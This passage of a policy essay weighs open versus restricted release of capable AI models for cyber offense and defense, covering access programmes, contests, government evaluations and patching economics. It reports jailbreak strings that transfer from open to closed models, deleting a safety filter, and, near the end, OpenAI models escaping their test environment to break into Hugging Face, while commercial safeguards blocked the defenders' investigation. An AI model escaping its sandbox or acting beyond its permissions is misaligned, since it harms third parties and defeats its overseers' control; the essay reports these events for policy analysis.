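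Social weaknesses may not always be hard to repair. A company can require employees to call back on a known number before making any large payment, which works however good the imitation is. If such a rule raised the chance of a fix to 0.9 and adoption to 0.8, the harm averted in the illustration would rise from 0.06 to 0.29, not far below the 0.35 added. A family that gets a desperate call from a supposed relative is in a worse position unless it has already agreed on a password. How easily people can organise a defence may matter more than whether the weakness is social or technical.

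### From papers to model weights

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about research publications. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied the same factors to model weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. An attacker who has the weights needs to supply much less. They estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Running it cost no more than 6 cents for a 750-word prompt. Some attacks would take only a few prompts, since one serious flaw may be enough to disrupt a power grid.

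Open weights also weaken safeguards. A user could remove the separate safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Open weights can even help attackers bypass safeguards in models whose weights are secret. Researchers used two open-weight models to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the same method worked against GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

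Flaws in AI models are harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. Developers may not be able to find the cause of a fault, because nobody fully understands how large models work inside. If a model cannot distinguish its user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a document, a small patch will not fix it. Even a good repair protects only the copies whose owners install it. An ordinary update usually improves a program for its owner, but a safety update to a model often removes something the owner could do before. People who want that ability, criminals most of all, have a reason to keep the old version.

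Seger and colleagues concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They thought that openness had brought large net benefits so far and that models had probably not yet reached the most dangerous level. They called their judgement about the offense-defense balance tentative.

### The reply from marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), written by 25 researchers including Narayanan, answered this kind of argument the following year. It objected that studies of misuse often describe what a criminal could do with an open model without comparing it with what the criminal could do already. For example, a model that repeats Wikipedia's information about a virus gives the criminal nothing new.

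Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. The analyst first identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risks and the defences that exist without open models. The remaining steps are to give evidence of the added risk, estimate how easily defenders could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and judged six incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right, but cannot show on its own that open models have made society less safe.

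They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the new tools on systems they knew better than attackers did, and nobody had shown them a case of criminals using open models this way.

They also examined fake intimate imagery, where they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had long been able to make such pictures with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models could learn to depict a particular person, took little skill to use, and often ran on a phone or laptop. They had already been used to harm real people. Restricting models that anyone could download was no longer feasible, although websites could still remove the pictures and the models tailored to make them.

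These judgements fit Shevlane and Dafoe's theory quite well. Defenders could manage the software risk, while the harm to people's privacy and reputation was hard to repair. The main disagreement is over what to compare a release with. Kapoor and colleagues measure its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and tools. Shevlane and Dafoe ask what would happen if the whole field followed the same policy. If ten laboratories in turn each release a model that raises some harm by 5 percent over the one before, each increase is small, but together they raise the harm by 63 percent. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for one developer deciding alone, but a government that makes rules for all developers should also consider the total.

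Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Their reassuring result about software depends on the assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models will not greatly change the balance.

### How the argument has aged

The students who copied GPT-2 were right that its secrecy could not last. By 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted, although the version OpenAI had withheld was about twelve times larger. Sometimes secrecy fails much sooner. In 2022 Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

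The fears about GPT-2 itself have held up less well. Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark, one of the people behind the 2019 announcement, said that using imagined future risks to justify present policies is a big problem. Willison quoted his remarks in another post that year. Clark still supported the original recommendation that governments monitor the technology more systematically.

The delay can now be measured for current models. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two on hacking tasks, the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models from January to September 2025, the gap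 had been six to ten months. The newer gap is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a few months, and such a delay helps only if defenders use it to prepare.

Closed models are also less secure than the argument for restriction tends to assume. In tests reported in the 2025 update, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning against treating a closed release as safe. But according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the 2026 edition of the report found misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. It also called for stronger infrastructure and institutions, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

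According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of that edition, criminal and state-linked groups actively use general-purpose AI for hacking, and it is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. This weakens one reason Kapoor and colleagues had for reassurance in 2024, the lack of known cases. But these groups can also use closed models, so their activity does not show how much open weights have helped them.

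## The case for funding defense widely and restricting the most dangerous knowledge

A government can try to influence whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, even if nobody can yet tell which it will be. It can fund protection before the threat arrives, let most research circulate freely, and restrict the small part that would help attackers most. People who favour this approach reject a single rule for all research, whether open or closed, because a fix for hospital software and instructions for making a pathogen call for different treatment.

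### Protection before the threat

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) proposed that funders and regulators consider related technologies together, speed up those that reduce a risk and, where they can, delay those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), changed the name but kept the argument.

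Clean energy is their main example. Anders Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, based partly on the same paper, explains how early support can change the order in which technologies mature. The price of a solar panel falls by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. Anyone who buys panels while solar power is still uncompetitive brings the next doubling closer.

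Sandberg sorts protective technologies by how they work. A safety technology changes the dangerous thing, like the code locks the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A defensive technology protects people without changing the dangerous thing, as a seat belt does without changing how the car drives. A substitute offers the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals did. Timing matters for all of them. Quantum computers may one day break nearly all current encryption, so researchers are already building replacements that should withstand them. The nuclear locks, by contrast, came late, and the military resented them so much that it may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

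Sandberg prefers speeding up protection because bans have a mixed record. They tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. They tend to fail when people can make or copy the technology cheaply in private. In the 1990s the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but anyone could copy the code. Training a frontier AI model takes a large data centre, but anyone can download its weights once they are released, so a restriction is much more likely to work before release than after.

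Having more independent groups also makes both harmful publication and useful defensive work more likely. If twenty laboratories decide separately whether to publish something harmful, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 64 percent. Sandberg and Bostrom call this the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic helps useful projects, because an unfashionable defence needs only one funder who sees its value. Society therefore benefits from many independent funders of defence, but it needs laboratories to consult one another before an irreversible release.

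The approach depends on forecasts, which often fail. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated his book and drew on it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature or when the technology improves gradually, and harder for general-purpose technologies. AI is general-purpose, so a funder can classify a tool for repairing software much more confidently than it can classify a cheaper way to train models. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that it is sometimes possible to predict a technology's effects and change its timing.

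### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people, but only in ways that do not give central authorities more power. He first set out this view in late 2023, in an essay answering a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023), and restated it a year later in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, and he expects easy attack to lead to a period of fighting and eventually to rule by the strongest.

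Buterin objects to putting all dangerous technology under one trusted agency, a policy that might appeal to someone who cared only about defence. He argues that the agency may itself be the danger, or may make mistakes that affect everyone. As an example of such a mistake, he cites the years that the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He also regards closed-source norms in biotechnology as a mild but harmful form of central control. So although he firmly supports funding defence, he is reluctant to support restrictions on knowledge.

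Critics in AI safety told Buterin that there would be no time to build all the defences he hoped for if AI matched people within three years and far surpassed them three years after that. He found this the most compelling objection to his first essay. In reply, he suggests legal liability, mainly for the people who use AI but also for the companies that build or offer it. Liability could even extend to the owners of computers that an AI hijacks during a catastrophic attack, which would give them a reason to secure their machines beforehand.

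If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly approval, which would cover every chip or none. Any one of the three could then halt the industry, which would centralise a lot of power in a programme meant to be decentralised. But none of them could use that power to favour a particular company or country.

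### What each restriction withholds

A laboratory has several options between full publication and full secrecy. A staged release, like that of GPT-2, withholds the strongest version only for some months. Structured access lets the laboratory withhold the weights for as long as it likes, but prevents outside scientists from studying the model's internal workings.

Tiered access is structured access applied to data. Anyone can download most of the records, which are harmless, and researchers who prove their identity and purpose can get more sensitive ones. The most dangerous records stay on a secure machine, where approved researchers can run analyses but cannot take a copy. Some developers of biological models go further and leave dangerous data out of training.

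The laboratory can also withhold the weights until independent evaluators have tested the model. A good test would include attempts to retrain it and remove its safeguards, since some users will try.

### The access programmes of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began the largest test of structured access so far. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders under Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction on the day it was announced.

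Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access to the model. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, but promised up to $100 million in free usage. It also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

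Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results on 22 May. The partners, by then about 50, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Anthropic published few technical details, because attackers could use them until people had installed the fixes.

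Anthropic used an AI model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were in fact high or critical. If the unchecked reports are equally reliable, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

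Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, and they had repaired 75. The count probably missed some repairs, and many of the reports were still recent. But several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. The $100 million in free usage can help them write repairs, but a person still has to check each one, and only the $4 million in donations could pay for that person's time. Government funding for defence could probably do a lot of good here for little money.

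Anthropic also sells businesses a tool that scans their code with its publicly available models. Customers using the tool with one of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to companies repairing their own code. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the 75 covers only serious flaws and Anthropic does not give the severity of the 2,100. Still, a weaker model may protect people better than a stronger one if someone is ready to fix the flaws it finds.

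Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project once they met its security requirements. The new organisations include suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards.

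OpenAI took a similar approach. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports that the company first offered its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to a "vetted" group of defenders, many of whom were also on Anthropic's list. R Street does not name them or describe any results, so most of the public evidence on such programmes comes from Anthropic. That evidence shows that the chosen defenders found many flaws, but it does not settle whether the restriction worked, because we do not know how many attacks it prevented or how many more flaws a wider group would have repaired.

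### Who chooses the defenders?

R Street mainly objects that such programmes favour large, well-known companies and leave everyone else exposed. It also fears that AI developers will spend money on lawyers and public relations to please whoever controls access, rather than on improving their products. The charge of favouritism has some support, since the launch partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

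Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The expanded programme includes roughly 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of those. Being left out can also matter in an emergency. During the July break-in, safeguards on leading models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help.

R Street also thinks the restriction does little to stop attackers. It cites tests by Aisle, a security start-up, in which all eight of the inexpensive open-weight models tested detected one of the best-known flaws Mythos had found. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so they did not have to search a whole operating system, and it sells security services itself. On CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce real software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.6 scored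 66.6 percent. R Street reads this as a sign that the public model was already very capable, but the gap also suggests that the chosen defenders had a real lead.

Choosing large organisations can also protect small ones. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a charity with three employees gets the fix in its next update. The charity gets no help with its own website or with an old payroll program that nobody maintains. Selecting organisations by how many people an attack could affect will nearly always exclude small ones like this, even though together they serve a large part of the population.

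Published criteria would at least let such organisations see why they were left out and argue that the rule is wrong. Anthropic has disclosed part of its rule, but an outsider cannot easily tell why one water company qualified and another did not. An appeals process would let a rejected hospital make its case to someone other than the company that rejected it. A public body could administer the criteria and hear appeals, and could reserve some places for small organisations or the contractors who maintain their systems.

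Public administrators also bring risks. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the company could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A single government order thus suddenly cut off defenders in the United States and allied countries. Buterin warns of this danger, and it is a reason to let an independent panel hear appeals against government decisions as well as company decisions.

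A time limit on restricted access would help too. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Even then, if Anthropic releases a stronger model every six months and admits the same partners first each time, those partners will always be ahead. Wider release alone does not solve this. When Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, it added safeguards against using the model's most advanced flaw-finding abilities, which are the ones a small defender would want.

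### Rules for open weights

Access programmes work only while the developer keeps the weights private. For models that anyone can download, the Centre for Future Generations proposes tiers that let developers release more once they have shown that the release is safe. It wants government AI safety institutes to set the risk thresholds and document how to test for them. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that backs each precise claim about the model with evidence. The think tank does not want one rule for all open models, since some of the ten most downloaded text generators were about 400 times larger than others. The proposal's main difficulties are that no common standard exists, formal standards take years, and developers in other countries can ignore them.

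The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an antitrust safe harbour only for laboratories that agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The leading American laboratories want this protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models.

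The Manhattan Institute's motive is largely competition with China. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American ones. The institute also cites a 2025 US government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking techniques, while the American comparison models complied with 8 percent. Openness alone does not explain the results, because OpenAI's own open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model did.

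The trade would probably give small companies more choice and lower prices, since any firm with servers can offer an open-weight model. But it would let the strongest laboratories work together more closely, which could increase concentration at the top. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. The models must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and they must not reveal their developers' most valuable secrets.

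The White House has considered a looser policy. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that a planned voluntary review of cybersecurity risks would focus on the most advanced American models and exempt open-weight ones. The report relied on three anonymous sources, and the White House had not yet published the plan. The exemption makes some sense while open models are less capable, because reviewing them would reveal fewer new dangers. But it depends on how a developer releases a model, not on what the model can do. As open models improve, a developer could avoid review by releasing a model's weights, which it cannot undo. The Centre for Future Generations had warned of a similar gap in European rules.

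By November officials were looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese open models without banning them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, one idea was to make American companies state on their websites that they use such models. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Customers would learn where a model came from, but not whether anyone had tested it. Officials would also have to decide which models count as Chinese, since the American coding tool Cursor's Composer 2 model is built on a version of the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi.

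Policy may change again after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill. Her version would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

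On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. A chip rule may delay the next model, although it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

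## Software security: whether defenders keep pace

A software flaw remains dangerous until somebody finds it, somebody writes a patch (a change to the code that removes it), and the people who run the program install the patch. An attacker has less to do, since one unpatched machine is enough. AI research that speeds up the search for flaws therefore helps both sides, and defenders gain much from it only if writing and installing patches keeps pace.

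Finding software flaws is now much faster than installing the fixes. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the security company Theori, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that AI can do in hours a software assessment that used to take several people six months. Theori sells such assessments, but the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's partners found in Project Glasswing also suggest that AI has sped up the work. Critical security updates to hospital equipment take an average of 491 days, according to *Operation Patchlight*, a proposal by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage for the Institute for Progress. Hospitals and utilities often run customised machines on which patches are hard to test, and they cannot patch some of these machines at all.

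Finding flaws faster can delay fixing them, because somebody has to check each report. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google was sending them valid reports without patches. A tool that proves a flaw is real and supplies a tested patch saves maintainers much of this work.

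### Who pays to repair free software

Much of the software at risk is open-source, which anyone may read, use and change for free. Brundage cites one assessment that 70 percent of the code in commercial use comes from open-source libraries. Repairs to this code are a public good, because once somebody has fixed a program, every user can have the fix, and nobody can easily charge those who did not contribute.

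Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw will cost each of 10,000 companies $50 on average, and that finding and repairing it costs $20,000. The repair saves $500,000 in total, but a company that pays for it alone loses $19,950, so each company is better off waiting for another to pay. By contrast, an attacker who finds the flaw first keeps the profit, which Brundage notes can reach millions of dollars from one ransomware attack.

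Large users pay for some of this work. Google, for example, runs OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service that covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. But Alpha-Omega, an open-source security programme whose record Brundage praises, has received only a few million dollars, while single flaws have sometimes caused billions of dollars of damage.

Brundage proposes that the United States raise $2.4 billion over three years from government, philanthropy and industry. $1.4 billion would fund nonprofit groups that use AI to search the most important open-source code for flaws and write patches, as well as people to check the results. The other $1 billion would support AI tools for the people who keep hospitals and power plants running. These people often work alone or in small teams, so security start-ups have little reason to build products for them. AI companies would also provide at least $1 billion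 a year in free or cheaper use of their models for five years. Tool makers could get this help whether or not they had won a grant, so that the first winners would not take over the market.

He expects a very good return even from a small improvement, though he does not estimate how large the improvement would be. Cyber incidents in health care cost more than $15 billion in 2023, so at $800 million a year the programme would pay for itself if it prevented about 5 percent of those losses. Patches alone might not prevent that much, since many breaches happen because organisations neglect basic precautions such as a second login check.

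### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US government had already paid for a large trial of the idea. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the final worked. The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the new flaws could not have been in the language models' training data. In some tasks a system had to search a whole program, and in others only a recent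 change to one.

Teams could earn up to six points for a patch that removed a flaw and left the program working, but at most two for proving the flaw with an input that made the program crash or misbehave. Points fell by up to half as time passed, and inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent at the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it. Its text also describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63, and the systems patched about 80 percent of those they found. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced 11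 patches for them.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost per success, where a success could be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on another tool's warning, or a bundle linking them. Repairing a single flaw could therefore take several successes. The teams spent about $359,000 in the final, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. This figure is on the high side, because seven systems were searching the same code and the count of patched flaws excludes the real ones. But it leaves out the cost of two years of development and $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams.

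The ranking depended more on reliable engineering than on clever research. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the security firm Trail of Bits. It earned most of its lead late in the contest, after the systems in second and third place had stopped working. Another team's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw and then crashed.

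Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the tasks were. Ordinary fuzzing, under good laboratory conditions, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. A general-purpose coding agent, given proof of each flaw, patched 33. They concluded that a system that applied these basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Language models helped most where the older tools were weak, as in Java programs, where fuzzing found only 4 of the 23 flaws, compared with 30 of the 40 in C programs. Many of the researchers come from institutions that competed, including Georgia Tech, although their main finding is unfavorable to the competitors.

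### What happened to the tools

All seven teams made their code public, four of them on the day of the results. By March 2026, more than half a year later, Chin and colleagues found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Most of the code still depended on the competition's cloud environment, which had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. The systems also came in large pieces, so it was hard to combine one team's method for finding flaws with another's method for patching them. By then, three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had published a guide to running its system locally, so "largely unusable" may slightly overstate the problem for those four.

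Chin and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, built a common platform that runs on a user's own machines and limits how much each system can spend on language models. They moved Team Atlanta's system to it and found 10 previously unknown flaws, three of them severe, in eight open-source projects. The platform can work with any project in Google's OSS-Fuzz. So the released code became useful to others, but only after additional engineering that the contest had not rewarded.

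The teams themselves had fewer difficulties. DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software. When the offer ended in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and DARPA had paid them $830,000.

Companies that run power grids, hospitals and similar services have been slower to adopt the tools. DARPA arranged introductions, but Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five such organisations when Nighswander spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. Some did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits did better by working with the US health department on medical devices. Manufacturers use many of the open-source packages that the teams repaired, so organisations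 that turned down the tools may still benefit from the repairs.

The finalists see low cost as their main advantage over the big AI companies. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that a company could pay $50,000 or $75,000 to have Claude search its code, yet learn little from the results. He has a competing tool to promote, but it is open source and his firm does not plan to sell it.

### How long the lead lasts

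Defenders gain time if they get a capable model before attackers can download an equivalent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this lead at four to seven months. It used two kinds of test, which gave somewhat different results.

The narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. AISI used 70 of them. The easiest 18 suit a technically trained person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 are for experts with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

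The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. On the range that AISI describes in detail, an attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for hacking. The lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro was behind the frontier on long attacks.

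AISI gives more weight to the narrow tasks because it used only a few ranges and could not always tell why a model got stuck. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, and a determined attacker might. It also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

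The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These savings would help small security teams as well as criminals who want to try the same attack on many targets.

A third Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was tested soon afterwards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed it well below the newest closed models. According to The Decoder, it still outperformed GLM-5.2. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the testing company Irregular put more weight on how quickly the model had caught up. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve anything in one set of long hacking scenarios. Closed models began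 solving some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so only months later.

The same lag in months leaves a larger capability gap when the leading models are improving faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task leading models can complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55 percent as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind about 36 percent. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. So open models can stay the same number of months behind and still be far less capable than the newest closed ones. That gap does not protect a hospital whose software an older model can already break into.

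In December 2026 AISI reported on a harder range, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newest model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, anyone could download a model with this ability by about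 mid-2027.

### What a lead is worth: an illustration

How much protection a lead buys depends on how fast people install patches. Suppose that defenders have a patch ready on the first day of their lead, and that the share of systems with the patch after t months is:

share patched = 1 − e^(−t/6)

The 6 is the average wait for the patch, in months. Under this assumption, a four-month lead protects about 49 percent of systems before attackers get an equivalent model, and a seven-month lead protects about 69 percent. Other waiting times give very different results. The last row uses 16 months, close to Brundage's 491 days for hospital equipment.

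| Average wait for the patch | Protected after 4 months | Protected after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 90% |
| 6 months | 49% | 69% |
| 16 months | 22% | 35% |

An organisation that takes three months on average to patch benefits more from a four-month lead than one that takes six months does from a seven-month lead. Even a seven-month lead leaves about two-thirds of hospital equipment exposed.

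Defenders also need time to find the flaw and write the patch. If this takes two months of a four-month lead, two months remain for installing the patch, and only 28 percent of systems are safe when the lead ends. An AI tool that did the first two steps instantly would raise this to 49 percent. Halving the average wait for installation from six months to three would have the same effect, even if discovery stayed as slow as before. With a seven-month lead, instant discovery protects 69 percent of systems and faster installation protects 81 percent. But research money goes more readily to discovery, which makes for better papers and contests.

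The formula is too favorable to defenders. It assumes that every system eventually gets the patch, but some old equipment never will. It also assumes that attackers learn nothing from the patch, but a skilled attacker can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. Finally, it assumes that the danger starts when the lead ends, but some attackers do not have to wait for an open model.

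### The Hugging Face incident from the defenders' side

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from their test environment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company responded, before it knew whose models were responsible.

Its monitoring system uses language models to separate real warnings from the many harmless ones, and this first revealed the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, staff wanted AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. They first tried leading commercial models, which they could reach only through the developers' servers. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

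Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The team used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the days the company would normally have expected. The team also didn't have to send the attack data or stolen credentials outside the company's systems, which would have been a good reason to run a model locally even if the commercial models had processed its requests.

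The company closed the intruder's entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. Because the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend, the company also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches somebody within minutes on any day. It advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

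OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July. It tightened controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow its work, and told the software's maker about the flaw its models had used to escape. It later shut down the unreleased model involved and asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the incident. It also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Alexander Martin of Recorded Future News reported that the programme lets the company use frontier models without the restrictive filters. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clem Delangue, also asked for $100 million of computing to build cyber defences and for details of the attack that the whole industry could study.

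The incident makes a good case for having a capable model under one's own control. A commercial supplier's rules may block defenders during an attack, when they have no time to apply for access. The incident also shows a practical benefit of having several developers with different policies, since a Chinese company's model was available when the American ones were not.

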